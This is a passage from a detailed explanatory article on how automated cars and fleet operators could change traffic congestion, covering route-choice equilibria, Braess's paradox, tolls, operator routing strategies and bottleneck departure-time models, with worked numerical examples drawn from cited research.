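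In that variant, automation doubles capacity on the cross road and raises it by 10 or 11 per cent on the others. Mehr and Horowitz report that traffic is still slower with full automation than with none, but their capacities give a total of 542.5, slightly better than the 544.8 at the start. The total does rise to 547.2 when a third of the cars are automated and all the automated cars use the cross road. Traffic can therefore slow down for a time even if automation adds capacity on every road and eventually makes traffic faster.

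### Several equilibria at once

That figure of 547.2 depends on which cars use the cross road, and the model does not determine this. At equilibrium all three routes take equally long, so no one has a reason to prefer one of them. But the cross road slows down sooner if human-driven cars fill it. More cars fit if they are automated, and the narrow roads then carry more traffic.

In the version where only the cross road gains capacity and half of the cars are automated, the total is 544.8 if people drive all the cars on the cross road and 552 if all of those cars are automated. Every value in between is also possible, and in each case no driver can save time by switching routes. A forecast that gives a single number for such a network therefore describes only one of many equilibria. The 518.6 that Mehr and Horowitz report is likewise the worst case for a capacity of 0.02. At the same automated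 share, the total could also stay at 504.3.

Different equilibria can have the same travel times. In another example, two units of traffic, half of them automated, choose between two identical routes. Automated cars need half as much space as human-driven cars on every road. At one extreme, a route carries all the automated cars and a quarter of the human-driven ones, 1.25 units in all. At the other extreme, it carries 0.75 units, all human-driven. Both routes take 3.5 minutes in either case. Mehr and Horowitz prove that total travel time is the same at every equilibrium when every road has the same ratio m/M. If the ratio differs between roads, total travel time can vary from one equilibrium to another.

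There may also be more than one equilibrium when automated cars do not simply take the quickest route. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) study automated cars that try to minimise everyone's total cost while human drivers minimise their own travel time. They note that the standard analysis shows that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one. If there are several, a company that coordinates a whole fleet's routes could influence which one a city ends up in.

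### A limit on the harm

If every road has the same ratio m/M, uneven adoption can raise total travel time by only a limited amount. Mehr and Horowitz show that the increase is at most a third when travel time rises linearly with traffic, whichever travellers get the automated cars.

Before automation, a road carrying x cars takes a + bx minutes to travel. Afterwards it takes a + bv minutes, where v is the traffic on it counted in human-driven cars, as in the auxiliary network. After automation everyone uses the quickest route available, so if all the drivers returned to their old routes while the new travel times stayed fixed, their total travel time could not be lower. The new total is therefore at most the sum of x(a + bv) over all roads.

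The square of x − v/2 is never negative, so xv is at most x² + v²/4. It follows that

x(a + bv) ≤ x(a + bx) + bv²/4

Summed over all roads, the first term on the right is the old total, and the second is at most a quarter of the new total, because the auxiliary network has the same travel times as the real one and no more cars. The new total is therefore at most the old total plus a quarter of the new one, so it is at most 4/3 of the old.

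For delay formulas with powers up to four, including the one from the Bureau of Public Roads, total travel time can rise to at most 2.151 times its old value. Mehr and Horowitz leave open whether any network comes close to either limit. The increase in the three-town network, 1.4 per cent, is far below both. The proof does not cover the Braess example, because its ratios differ.

### Tolls

The harm in these examples comes from drivers choosing their own routes. A planner could keep every car on the route it used before automation, and no road would be slower. In the three-town network, the best plan keeps all 20 A–C drivers on the direct road. Under that plan, automating the A–B cars cuts total travel time from 10,589 to 10,372, whereas it raises the total when drivers choose for themselves.

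Once the A–B cars are automated, a toll on the A–B road worth 15.75 minutes of an A–C driver's time would make the trip through B no better than the direct road. The model assumes fixed demand, so the A–B drivers would pay the toll and keep driving, though in reality some might not.

*Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) examines tolls. Zahedi Mehr's dissertation gives an example in which charging every car on a road the same toll can't reach the optimum. The best uniform tolls in that network achieve a total of 195.6, when the lowest possible is 193.5. If every road has the same ratio m/M, tolls that differ by type of car always reach the optimum. Each car pays for the delay it causes others, so an automated car that needs a third of the space of a human-driven one pays a third of the toll. *Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with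 Mixed Autonomy* (2019) covers tolls where the ratios differ from road to road.

### Fixed demand and full information

The examples assume fixed demand, so they leave out the extra travel that faster roads attract. In the three-town network, more driving from A to B would partly protect the B–C drivers. If the number of automated A–B cars doubled to 34, the A–B trip would take 12.3 minutes instead of 9.5. Because this would make the route through B less attractive to A–C drivers, the B–C trip would take 93.8 minutes instead of 95.25. If traffic grew in proportion to capacity, as Duranton and Turner found for interstates, 68 automated A–B cars would fill the space that 17 cars used to take. Every trip would take as long as it did before automation, and 51 more people would be travelling.

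The model also assumes that drivers know how long each route takes and switch to save even a few seconds. Real drivers may not notice a small saving or think it worth switching for. In what researchers call a boundedly rational user equilibrium, drivers keep their route unless another is quicker by more than some margin. In the three-town network, a modest margin is enough to reverse the result. If the A–C drivers ignore savings of less than five minutes on a trip of about 106 minutes, fewer of them switch to the route through B, and the total is about 10,666, just below its original value.

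Navigation apps reduce that margin by pointing drivers to small savings. Zahedi Mehr cites Los Angeles, where shortcuts suggested by apps such as Waze have led to unsafe turns. Better information does not always help traffic as a whole. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) points out that fully informed drivers may crowd onto clear roads when it would be better overall if some took a longer route. It also notes that during accidents or lane closures, drivers with no information can do far worse than those who know road conditions. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2018) studies a version of the paradox that arises from information about the network instead of a new road.

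### Whether real roads meet the conditions

Cities have many origins and destinations, so the guarantee that traffic won't get slower depends on equal capacity gains across roads and even adoption, both of which are unlikely.

The recordings that Lyu and colleagues analysed suggest that the ratio m/M changes with speed, so automated cars could increase capacity on a motorway and reduce it on a slow street. The gains could also differ if only some roads are equipped for automation. *Network user equilibrium problems with infrastructure-enabled autonomy* considers roads fitted with sensors, computers and radio links that do part of the driving, which makes the cars cheaper. These cars could drive themselves only on the equipped roads, so automation would add no capacity on other roads.

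The auxiliary network no longer works when connected cars follow closely only behind one another, because the space each one needs depends on the vehicle in front of it and no fixed fraction μ can represent that. Suppose half of all cars are of this kind, they need half the usual space when they follow each other, and drivers choose between two identical roads. If the two kinds of car mix evenly, traffic takes up 12.5 per cent less space than with no automation. If all the connected cars use one road, along with about a fifth of the human drivers, traffic takes up 21 per cent less. Both outcomes are equilibria, so total travel time can vary even though the two roads gain capacity equally.

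Adoption will probably be uneven as well, because people with higher incomes can buy the cars sooner and a robotaxi service may cover only part of a city.

When the conditions don't hold, automation can slow traffic but doesn't always. In one of Mehr and Horowitz's networks with unequal ratios, travel time falls as automation spreads, at both the best and the worst equilibrium. The harmful cases also depend on how much traffic there is. In the three-town network, automating the A–B cars would lower total travel time if fewer than 54 drivers, instead of 90, went from B to C.

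Mehr and Horowitz cite earlier work that found Braess's paradox to be common in traffic networks, but direct evidence is scarce. Congestion in the area fell when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway. A closure can also lead people to cancel trips or take the train, so these cases do not show that rerouting alone caused the improvements. The evidence for automated cars comes from models and simulations. *Control and Management of Urban Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, a research summary for California's transport department, Caltrans, suggests a field test to verify its simulated results. To tell whether a city is at risk, planners would need to know how much capacity automation adds on each of its main roads and which trips the first automated cars will make.

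## Fleets that choose routes for many cars at once

In Mehr and Horowitz's networks, each driver ignores the delay that their car adds to other people's trips. A company that routes thousands of cars has a reason to consider the part of that delay that affects its own passengers.

In the earlier example, 1,500 drivers choose between a long road that takes 20 minutes and a short road that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. When drivers choose for themselves, every trip takes 20 minutes. A single operator that routed all the cars to minimize total travel time would achieve the system optimum, in which the average trip takes 18.3 minutes.

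An operator with 500 of the cars cannot reduce congestion. Whichever road it uses, the other 1,000 drivers fill the short road until it takes 20 minutes. An operator with 1,000 cars does best to send 250 of them down the short road. All 500 independent drivers also take that road, and their trip takes 17.5 minutes, while the operator's passengers average 19.4. On these two roads, a fleet needs more than a third of the cars to reduce congestion, and even then independent drivers get a faster trip than the fleet's passengers do on average.

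### Two routes and drivers who learn

The drivers in that example know every travel time and care about nothing else. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated more realistic ones. Each day 1,000 people drive across a river by one of two routes. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500 cars, and route B takes 15 minutes and has a capacity of 800. With q cars on a route of capacity Q, the trip takes

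t = t₀(1 + (q/Q)²)

Each driver estimates the travel time on both routes and learns only from their own trips. After a trip, the new estimate for the route taken is 80 per cent of the old estimate plus 20 per cent of that day's travel time, and the estimate for the other route does not change. Drivers also have a fixed liking or dislike for each route, drawn at random and, for many of them, equivalent to several minutes of travel time. They usually take the route that looks better given their estimates and preferences, but a tenth of the time they pick at random.

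After 200 days, a single operator takes over some of the cars. They drive exactly as before, so changes in following distance don't affect the results. Each morning the operator knows how many human drivers will take each route, and it divides its own cars between the routes to suit its objective. A selfish operator minimises the total travel time of its own cars, a social one minimises everyone's, and an altruistic one minimises the human drivers'. A malicious operator tries to maximise the human drivers' travel time, however long its own passengers' trips take. A disruptive operator also tries to slow human drivers, but gives some weight to its own cars' travel time.

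Jamróz and colleagues found that a selfish operator's fleet gains at human drivers' expense when it is small, but makes human drivers' trips faster when it is large. The effect changed when the fleet made up around 25 per cent of the cars. The table gives approximate travel times in minutes, calculated from the published parameters, assuming that drivers' estimates of travel times have settled at the true values.

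| Fleet's share of cars | Part of the fleet on route A | Fleet | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 10% | 100% | 14.2 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| 20% | 77% | 14.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 60% | 15.2 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 59% | 15.1 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| 100% | 60% | 14.8 | – | 14.8 |

In this calculation the turning point comes a little later than in the simulation, at 31 per cent.

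Before the fleet arrives, route A takes 13.8 minutes and route B takes 17.6. The gap persists because some drivers prefer B. The fleet's operator has no such preference, so it sends every car along A while the fleet is small. This slows the drivers already on A and pushes some of them onto B. Once the fleet has more than about 12 per cent of all cars, its cars delay each other enough on A that the operator moves some to B. When the fleet has half of all cars, the operator keeps so many off A that human drivers save 20 seconds a trip compared with before the fleet arrived. The fleet's passengers then have slightly longer trips than when they drove themselves.

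A small fleet does modest harm, delaying each human driver by about 15 seconds when it has 10 per cent of the cars. This harm depends on people leaving the faster route underused. If drivers cared only about time, both routes would take 16.4 minutes, and a selfish fleet with less than about a third of the cars could not change that. When Jamróz and colleagues made drivers' preferences less varied, large fleets shortened travel times for both fleet cars and human drivers, and human drivers gained more. In very heavy traffic, being in the fleet made little difference to anyone's travel time.

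The researchers argue that a real city, with many more routes and less predictable traffic, would give an operator more opportunities to outdo human drivers. But the operator in their model forecasts human choices perfectly, whereas a real company would have to estimate them. The researchers also acknowledge that new technology might give human drivers better information than the model assumes.

### Other objectives, and who would join

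By the same calculation, a social operator with 10 per cent of the cars instead sends them all along B, where the trip takes 18.1 minutes. The average trip falls to 14.6 minutes for human drivers and 14.9 minutes for all travellers. With about 22 per cent of the cars, the operator reaches the system optimum, but its passengers then take 18.8 minutes while human drivers average 13.7. Few people would pay for that service unless the ride were cheap or very comfortable.

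When a large fleet pursues the altruistic objective, the operator crowds its own cars onto one route to clear the other for human drivers, and the average trip becomes much longer. Large malicious and disruptive fleets can slow everyone down. The operator can change its cars' routes overnight, while drivers need days to revise their estimates, so traffic swings back and forth between the routes.

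Jamróz and colleagues also let people join and leave the fleet. They multiplied travel time in the fleet by a discount factor, which works like θ in the single-road example. At 0.8, a 20-minute ride feels like 16 minutes. With no discount, a selfish fleet settled at around 20 per cent of the cars, a share at which its passengers gain and human drivers lose. More comfortable rides led to larger fleets.

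Malicious and disruptive operators generally ended up with the most customers, because people give up driving if it becomes bad enough. The researchers conclude that a company might choose such a strategy to gain market share. This result is their least certain, because they had little evidence on how people switch between driving and the service and used a simplified rule. Their model also has no fares and no rival company, so anyone who disliked the service could only go back to driving.

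### Automated cars that learn separately

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, by Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2024), tests similar objectives without a central operator. It simulates each vehicle individually on the street map of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Each of the 1,200 drivers can choose among three routes.

Once the human drivers had settled into a pattern, the researchers replaced 377 of them with automated cars. The cars shared an objective, which determined their rewards, and each learned by trial and error which routes earned it the highest reward. They did not communicate or plan together. The automated cars learned for 3,000 simulated days while the human drivers' knowledge stayed fixed, and then both groups learned for another 2,000. The table shows the change in average travel time from before the automated cars arrived.

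| What each automated car tries to do | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten its own trip and those of other automated cars | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and lengthen human drivers' | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and everyone's | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten everyone's, with no extra weight on its own | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
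| Lengthen human drivers' | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four rows are almost identical. As long as each car's own trip counted towards its reward, the fleet's cars crowded onto the best routes and displaced some human drivers. Total travel time still fell slightly, so the fleet saved more time than the human drivers lost.

In the fifth row, the cars made traffic slower although the researchers rewarded them for making it faster. The most likely reason is that they failed to learn. One car among 1,200 hardly affects the average, so it can learn little from its reward about whether it chose well. Theory supports this explanation. Yi and Wei prove that cars which each try to minimise everyone's travel time reach the same equilibrium as a fleet that a central planner routes for that purpose, provided that each extra car slows a road at least as much as the one before. The cars in their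 model know how much delay they cause, whereas the cars in Csömör had to discover it.

These are averages of three runs in one small town, where trips take between 40 seconds and just over 3 minutes on empty roads. A change of 0.7 per cent there amounts to seconds, and human drivers' travel times fell on some trips and rose on others.

### Routes that vary from day to day

An operator that wants as many customers as possible may have a reason to make traffic unpredictable. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) shows this with two identical roads. Driving down either road takes 1 + q units of time, where q is the fraction of all cars that use it, so if cars split evenly, every trip takes 1.5 units.

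Nine in ten travellers like being driven, and a minute in a fleet car feels to them like 0.7 minutes of driving. The other tenth dislike it, and a minute feels to them like 1.3 minutes of driving. If the fleet's routes are the same every day, this tenth will never join, because even if the operator always gave them the faster road, they would rather drive it themselves.

The operator therefore picks one of the roads at random each morning and sends 90 per cent of all cars down it. That road takes 1.9, and the other takes 1.1. Reluctant passengers always get the clear road, and their trip feels like 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43. Everyone else gets the crowded one, which feels like 1.9 × 0.7 = 1.33. A person who left the fleet would not know which road was clear that day, and could expect 1.5 on either. Nobody has a reason to leave, so the operator keeps the whole market. The average trip takes 1.82, 21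 per cent longer than with an even split.

Unpredictable trips are also worse for independent drivers than the average time suggests, because drivers have to allow for a bad day. If being a minute late is twice as bad as being a minute early, their best choice is to allow 1.9 every day, which raises their effective travel time from 1.5 to 1.9. The model assumes that fleet passengers avoid this increase, because the operator knows the day's pattern and can collect them at the right time.

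Even enthusiasts become worse off as the fleet grows. When the operator first enters the market, it copies the routes that people already use, and an enthusiast's trip feels like 1.05. Once everyone uses the fleet, the same person's trip feels like 1.33, although driving alone would be worse.

The strategy works only if independent drivers can't tell which road is clear. A driver with a live traffic map could take the clear road, with a travel time of 1.1, which is better than any passenger gets, and the fleet would start losing customers. Random routes are also worthwhile only if some people dislike automated cars. If everyone found the fleet at least as pleasant as driving, the operator could keep them all by copying the routes they would have chosen themselves.

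### Passengers who accept a slower route

Differences between passengers can also help an operator reduce congestion. In another example from the same work, road A takes 1 + 2q and road B takes 2 + q, where q is the share of cars on that road. When drivers choose for themselves, the trip takes 2.33 on either road. The system optimum puts half of the cars on each road, so that A takes 2 and B takes 2.5, for an average of 2.25. Ordinary drivers on B would then switch to A until both roads took 2.33 again.

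Suppose instead that everyone is in the fleet and half of the passengers find riding at least 20 per cent less of a burden than driving. The operator can send that half along B every day and everyone else along A. For the passengers on B, the trip feels like 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 or less, so they would gain nothing by driving themselves on A. Traffic is at the system optimum, and no one has a reason to leave the fleet.

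Write γ for how a minute in the fleet feels to a passenger compared with a minute of driving. To keep everyone with routes that don't vary, the operator must satisfy

average travel time ≤ fastest route's time × average of 1/γ

In the example, the right-hand side is at least 2 × 1.125 = 2.25, which is just enough. The operator must also know who has a low γ, because it has to send those people by the slow road. If it rotated everyone between the roads to be fair, all passengers would need a γ of 8/9 or less, and a single person who didn't mind driving would make the arrangement fail.

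People might also accept a slower route to help others. In *Altruistic Autonomy* (2020), cited by Yi and Wei, Bıyık and colleagues found that even a small degree of altruism can greatly reduce total travel time on parallel roads. In the example of the long and short roads, if all 1,500 drivers accepted a trip one minute longer than the quickest available, 900 could take the short road in 19 minutes and 600 the long one in 20. The average would fall from 20 minutes to 19.4, more than a third of the way to the optimum.

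A few very altruistic cars among many selfish drivers may achieve nothing. The route for such a car is chosen by adding the delay it causes others to its own travel time. On the short road with 1,000 cars, its trip would take 20 minutes and delay others by a total of 10 minutes, so it takes the long road, and a selfish driver takes its place on the short one.

A small share of altruistic cars can even increase total travel time. Yi and Wei give an example based on the network from Braess's paradox, with an extra direct road between the start and the destination. Total travel time rises as the share of altruistic cars grows from zero to about 5 per cent. The altruists take the slow direct road to relieve the others, but selfish drivers then change their routes and save less time than the altruists lose.

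The shape of the network determines whether this can happen. For a family of delay formulas that includes the Bureau of Public Roads formula, Yi and Wei prove that altruistic cars never increase total travel time if all routes pass through the same points in the same order and differ only in the roads they take between those points. If all routes take equally long when empty, altruistic cars don't change the total.

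### When the operator sets prices

The operators described so far have cared about travel time or market share. A profit-seeking operator may manage congestion differently, as Boffa, Fedele and Iozzi (2023) show in *Congestion and incentives in the age of driverless fleets*. In their model, a single company carries a fixed share of travellers and everyone else drives independently. Travellers use two identical lanes, which could also represent two routes. People differ in how much they mind delay, and those who mind it most also gain most from travelling.

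A planner would make the lanes unequal, putting 61 per cent of travellers in a slow lane and the 39 per cent who mind delay most in a fast one. If everyone travels, the total burden of congestion, weighted by how much each person minds it, is about 6 per cent lower than with equal lanes. A company can't arrange this if its drivers choose their own lanes, but with driverless cars it can, by selling cheap places in the slow lane and expensive ones in the fast lane.

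The company can keep one lane faster than the other only if it has more than half of the travellers. Otherwise, the independent travellers move into the faster lane until the two are equally fast. This threshold applies when nobody stays at home, and it is higher if fares keep some people off the road. Because the company can charge more for the fast lane when the slow lane is worse, it makes the gap wider than the planner would once it has more than about 70 per cent of travellers.

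If the company carries everyone, 79 per cent of passengers end up in the slow lane. The weighted burden of congestion is then 14 per cent higher than with equal lanes, and the average delay in minutes is a third higher. The company considers the delay its cars cause each other only as far as it affects what passengers will pay. This makes it less likely that a dominant operator would route traffic as a planner would.

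The company can also raise fares until some people stop travelling, which reduces traffic, but the lost trips may have been worth more than the delay they caused. A planner would keep people off the road when congestion is very unpleasant, whereas the company prices people out when congestion matters little, because travellers then differ more in what they will pay and it earns more from high fares than from carrying everyone. Boffa and colleagues find that the company prices out no more people with driverless cars than with ordinary ones, and sometimes fewer, so switching to driverless cars can raise or lower welfare.

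They propose that independent travellers pay a congestion charge that depends on the lane, while the fleet faces a congestion-based tax combined with a subsidy. The subsidy might exceed the tax, in which case the government would have to pay the company. That could be hard to defend to voters, but a charge designed for independent travellers would not remove the company's incentive to make one lane too slow.

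### How current systems choose routes

Ride-hailing fleets with human drivers already carry many people, but Boffa and colleagues knew of none that dictated routes in this way. Checking that drivers complied would be expensive, and many drivers are independent contractors, but neither obstacle applies to automated cars.

It is less clear how automated cars choose routes now. Brown and Das (2026), in *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities*, write that self-driving systems "often replicate the same selfish routing preferences observed in human drivers". They attribute this to empirical observations, but the two sources they cite are company documents: a 2023 Waymo item entitled *User-controlled route selection for autonomous vehicles* and the part of Tesla's Model 3 manual about selecting an alternate route. Judging by their titles, both concern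 ways for a person to choose the route. The claim is plausible, since people mostly choose what suits them, but it is unconfirmed, because neither title suggests a record of the routes that cars took.

If it is right, automated cars leave route choice much as it is today, and perhaps closer to Wardrop's equilibrium, because software can detect small savings that people miss. A robotaxi company could later change its routing with a software update. Outsiders might not notice, though Jamróz and Kucharski have begun to study how to detect coordinated routing. An operator doesn't need to own cars. Jamróz and colleagues point out that the subscribers to a route guidance service would count as a fleet if the service planned their routes together.

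According to Boffa and colleagues, ride-hailing fleets made 15 per cent of vehicle trips within San Francisco in 2016. A single operator with that share would be too small to make the two lanes unequal. In the two-route simulation, a selfish fleet with that share saves its passengers time and delays everyone else slightly. None of these models includes the miles that a fleet's cars drive empty between passengers, which would add traffic at any market share.

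## Departure times when time in the car can be used

The route-choice models hold the time of travel fixed. But many commuters leave early or late to avoid the worst traffic, and they have less reason to do so if they can read or sleep in the car. Economists study the choice of departure time with the bottleneck model, which William Vickrey introduced in 1969.

### The morning queue

Each morning N commuters drive to work through a single narrow point, such as a bridge, that lets s cars through per hour. They all want to arrive at the same time, but the bridge cannot carry them all at once, so a queue forms and most people arrive early or late. An hour in the queue costs a commuter α, an hour at work before the desired time costs β, and an hour of lateness costs γ. In the simplest version of the model, the rest of the trip takes no time.

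In equilibrium nobody can do better by leaving at a different time, so every commuter bears the same total cost. The first to arrive meets no queue and pays only for being early. The last also meets no queue, because otherwise this person could leave home later, wait less and still arrive at the same time. The bridge is full between these two arrivals, so the rush lasts N/s hours. If the first commuter is E hours early and the last is L hours late, then

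βE = γL and E + L = N/s

Solving for E and multiplying by β gives the cost of every commute:

c = βγ/(β + γ) × N/s

The cost of queueing, α, does not appear in this formula and affects only the length of the queue. For someone who arrives exactly on time, the whole of c comes from waiting, so the longest wait of the morning is c/α.

Suppose each hour of travel costs a commuter $6.40 (α), each hour of arriving early costs $3.90 (β) and each hour of arriving late costs $15.21 (γ). These values are in the proportions that Small estimated in 1982. If the rush lasts two hours and everyone wants to be at work at 9:00, each commute costs $6.21. The first commuter arrives at 7:24 and the last at 9:24. The one who arrives at 9:00 leaves home at 8:02 and queues for 58 minutes.

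If everyone has an automated car that cuts α by 30 per cent, to $4.48, the first and last commuters still do not queue, so their costs and arrival times stay the same. Everyone else's cost must still equal theirs. If the longest wait stayed at 58 minutes, arriving on time would cost only $4.35, so more people would aim for 9:00. The queue would grow until the longest wait reached 83 minutes, when arriving on time would no longer be cheaper. The four-fifths of commuters who arrive by 9:00 would then leave home over a period of 12 minutes instead of 37.

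Queueing has cancelled the whole gain in comfort, even though the number of drivers has not changed. In the earlier single-road example, extra traffic offset only about a quarter of the gain. People still benefit on any part of the trip outside the queue. If the commute also includes 20 minutes on an open road, each person saves 64 cents there.

The model requires α to be greater than β, because otherwise people would rather sit in the queue than reach work early. In the example, α equals β if automation reduces α by 39 per cent. As α approaches β, departures bunch together until everyone who will arrive by 9:00 leaves at 7:24, and the longest wait is 96 minutes. In *The short-run and long-run equilibria for commuting with autonomous vehicles*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that people generally have more freedom in and around an office than in a car, though they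 accept that there may be exceptions.

### When some commuters still drive themselves

Automated cars do make commuting cheaper for the people who get them first. Van den Berg and Verhoef (2015), in *Robot Cars and Dynamic Bottleneck Congestion*, showed that people who mind queueing less travel in the middle of the rush, where waits are long but arrival times are good. Ordinary drivers travel at its edges. If a share f of commuters have automated cars, and a minute of queueing in one is θ times as costly as in an ordinary car, an ordinary driver's commute still costs c, while an automated one costs

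c(θ(1 − f) + f)

The table applies this to the example, with θ = 0.7 and no change in capacity.

| Share with automated cars | Cost to an ordinary driver | Cost to an automated-car user | Average cost | Average wait (minutes) | Longest wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.21 | – | $6.21 | 29 | 58 |
| 25% | $6.21 | $4.81 | $5.86 | 30 | 64 |
| 50% | $6.21 | $5.28 | $5.74 | 32 | 71 |
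| 75% | $6.21 | $5.74 | $5.86 | 36 | 77 |
| 100% | – | $6.21 | $6.21 | 42 | 83 |

The first person to get an automated car saves $1.86 a trip. Each later adopter reduces that saving for the other adopters, because they all want to travel in the middle of the rush. Drivers of ordinary cars are no worse off, because the queue grows only at times when they are not in it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that total waiting time increases with the share of automated cars, and that the share that minimises total cost is always at least half. Adding 20 minutes of open road to the example raises that share to 67 per cent. If the open stretch takes at least as long as the longest wait before automation, total cost is lowest when every car is automated. These totals leave out the extra fuel use and crowded streets that come with longer queues, and the researchers say these effects could make adoption inefficient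 for society.

### How much capacity would help

Van den Berg and Verhoef also let automated cars pass through the bottleneck faster. If each one needs a fraction r of the road space of an ordinary car, the two costs become

ordinary: c(1 − f + rf)

automated: c(θ(1 − f) + rf)

Each additional automated car now benefits ordinary drivers, because the rush gets shorter as its start and end move closer to 9:00. Once everyone has an automated car, each commute costs rc.

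If headways fall from 1.8 to 1.2 seconds, r is two-thirds. The cost of a commute drops to $4.14 and the longest wait is 55 minutes, slightly shorter than before automation. With cautious cars that keep a headway of 2.4 seconds, the cost rises to $8.28 and the longest wait to 111 minutes. Once everyone has switched, any rise in capacity lowers costs, but the longest wait grows unless capacity rises by at least 43 per cent.

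Before that point, new adopters help existing users of automated cars only if they free enough road space to outweigh the extra queueing they cause. In their base case, Van den Berg and Verhoef assume that automation cuts the value of travel time by 20 per cent and eventually doubles capacity, with half of the increase coming from the last tenth of cars to switch. Under these assumptions, each new automated car raises travel costs for existing users until about 52 per cent of commuters have switched, and lowers them after that.

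The increase might come sooner with connected cars that keep short gaps only behind one another, because in this model they all travel in the middle of the rush, where they would mostly follow each other. The researchers still assume that the increase comes late, because the two kinds of car may meet elsewhere on the network and because real commuters differ in other ways that would mix the two kinds together.

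Buyers of automated cars ignore the road space their cars free and the queueing they cause. A competitive market still sells the number of automated cars that is best for society with the base-case figures for the United States, but too few with the figures for the Netherlands, where time is worth less and the cars cost more per trip.

### A tax on self-driving cars

A tax looks better than a subsidy if capacity stays fixed. Kataoka (2018), in *Self-driving technology and bottleneck congestion*, assumes that automated cars pass through the bottleneck no faster than others, and that commuters can choose between ordinary cars, automated cars and public transport. The first and last drivers of the morning do not queue, so they have no use for automation and keep ordinary cars. Their costs determine everyone else's. Cheaper equipment or a more comfortable ride therefore does not change how many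 people drive or the cost of a commute, and the social cost of commuting by car does not fall.

A tax on automated cars reduces the wait. If the equipment in the example is free, everyone uses it. If the government then charges 93 cents a trip, drivers who would wait less than 29 minutes go back to ordinary cars, which leaves half of commuters in automated ones. The average wait falls from 42 minutes to 32. Every commute still costs $6.21, including the tax for those who pay it, but the government now collects an average of 47 cents per commuter that was previously lost in the queue.

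Kataoka explains this as a rent on arriving at the desired time. People will compete for a 9:00 arrival until its advantage is gone, either by waiting, which benefits nobody, or by paying money that someone else can spend. Since commuters are equally well off whatever the tax, the best tax is the one that raises the most revenue. This tax is a rough substitute for a toll that varies through the morning. In the example, a toll that rose to $6.21 for arrivals at 9:00 would remove the queue and raise an average of $3.10 per commuter, more than six times as much as the tax.

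The finding that better technology brings no benefit depends on assuming that driving outside the queue takes no time and that capacity is fixed. If the trip included a stretch of open road, a more comfortable car would lower the social cost. Kataoka justifies fixed capacity by arguing that people already concentrate and drive efficiently as they leave a bottleneck such as a toll gate. Automation might even reduce capacity there, since automated cars kept longer headways than people at low speed in the recordings that Lyu and colleagues analysed. But Kataoka acknowledges that some bottlenecks come from crashes, or from drivers who unknowingly slow down where a road starts to climb. If automation removed enough of these, congestion could ease and a subsidy might be justified.

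### Breakfast or email

A single reduction in α does not distinguish between a better seat, an hour's sleep and an hour's work. Pudāne (2020) argues in *Departure time choice and bottleneck congestion with automated vehicles* that these affect departure times differently. Someone who can eat breakfast in the car can leave home earlier, while someone who can answer email there has less need to arrive at work on time.

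In her version of the model, an hour at home is worth α, and an hour at work is worth α − β before the desired arrival time and α + γ after it. A traveller who does home or work activities in the car gets a fraction of their usual value. A "Home" car suits sleeping, dressing and eating, a "Work" car suits work, and a "Universal" car suits both.

A Home car that provides a quarter of the value of being at home lowers the cost of queueing by a quarter, as in the basic model. In the running example, the longest wait rises from 58 minutes to 78. A Work car that provides a quarter of the value of being at work raises the longest wait to only about 64.5 minutes, because work done before 9:00 is worth $2.50 an hour, compared with $6.40 for time at home. Work cars also make people more willing to arrive late, so more of the queueing happens after 9:00. Universal cars produce the same longest wait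 as Home cars and also add to the queue after 9:00.

Pudāne finds that every type of self-driving car lengthens queues if capacity does not change, and that Work cars lengthen them the least. The rush starts and ends at the same times with every type, so each commute still costs $6.21 if everyone has the same type and the trip involves no driving outside the queue.

She also considers roads without congestion, assuming that the value of being at home falls gradually through the morning while the value of being at work rises. Home-car users then leave earlier than ordinary drivers, and Work-car users leave later. Departures would be more spread out in a city with both groups, by at most the length of the trip.

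Yu, van den Berg and Verhoef (2019), in *Autonomous cars and dynamic bottleneck congestion revisited*, reach a similar conclusion for roads that automated and ordinary cars share. Users of automated cars travel early in the rush if the car is a much better substitute for home than for work, late if it is a much better substitute for work, and in the middle otherwise, as in the simpler model. With Small's proportions, this middle range is wide. It covers cars whose improvement over an ordinary car is between about 0.3 and 2.6 times as large for home activities as for work.

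When automated cars move to one side of the rush hour, ordinary drivers gain because they face less competition on the other side. In the main example, automation makes an hour in the car worth €4 more as a substitute for time at home and €1 more as a substitute for time at work. If automated cars are sold at cost, everyone buys one. The best outcome is for 95 per cent of commuters to have one, which requires a tax of €1.81 a trip. If automation had raised the cost of a car by more than €7.10 a trip, too few people would buy one and a subsidy would be better.

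In another version of this example, more people commute as the cost of commuting falls. When everyone has an automated car, the number of commuters rises by 10 per cent and the best tax rises to €2.82. The formula behind the 10 per cent counts the uncongested part of the drive twice. Counting it once, with demand equally sensitive to cost, gives about 8 per cent.

The two models differ on whether commuters keep any of the comfort gain. In Yu and colleagues' model, with the example's figures and an automated car for everyone, the combined cost of queueing and of arriving early or late falls by 43 per cent, even with unchanged capacity, because the car changes β and γ as well as α. This is hard to justify for commuters who arrive early without having queued, since they spend the same hour at the same desk whichever car brought them. In Pudāne's model the car matters only while someone is in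 it, which is more plausible, and queueing again cancels the gain.

### Shared cars and their fares

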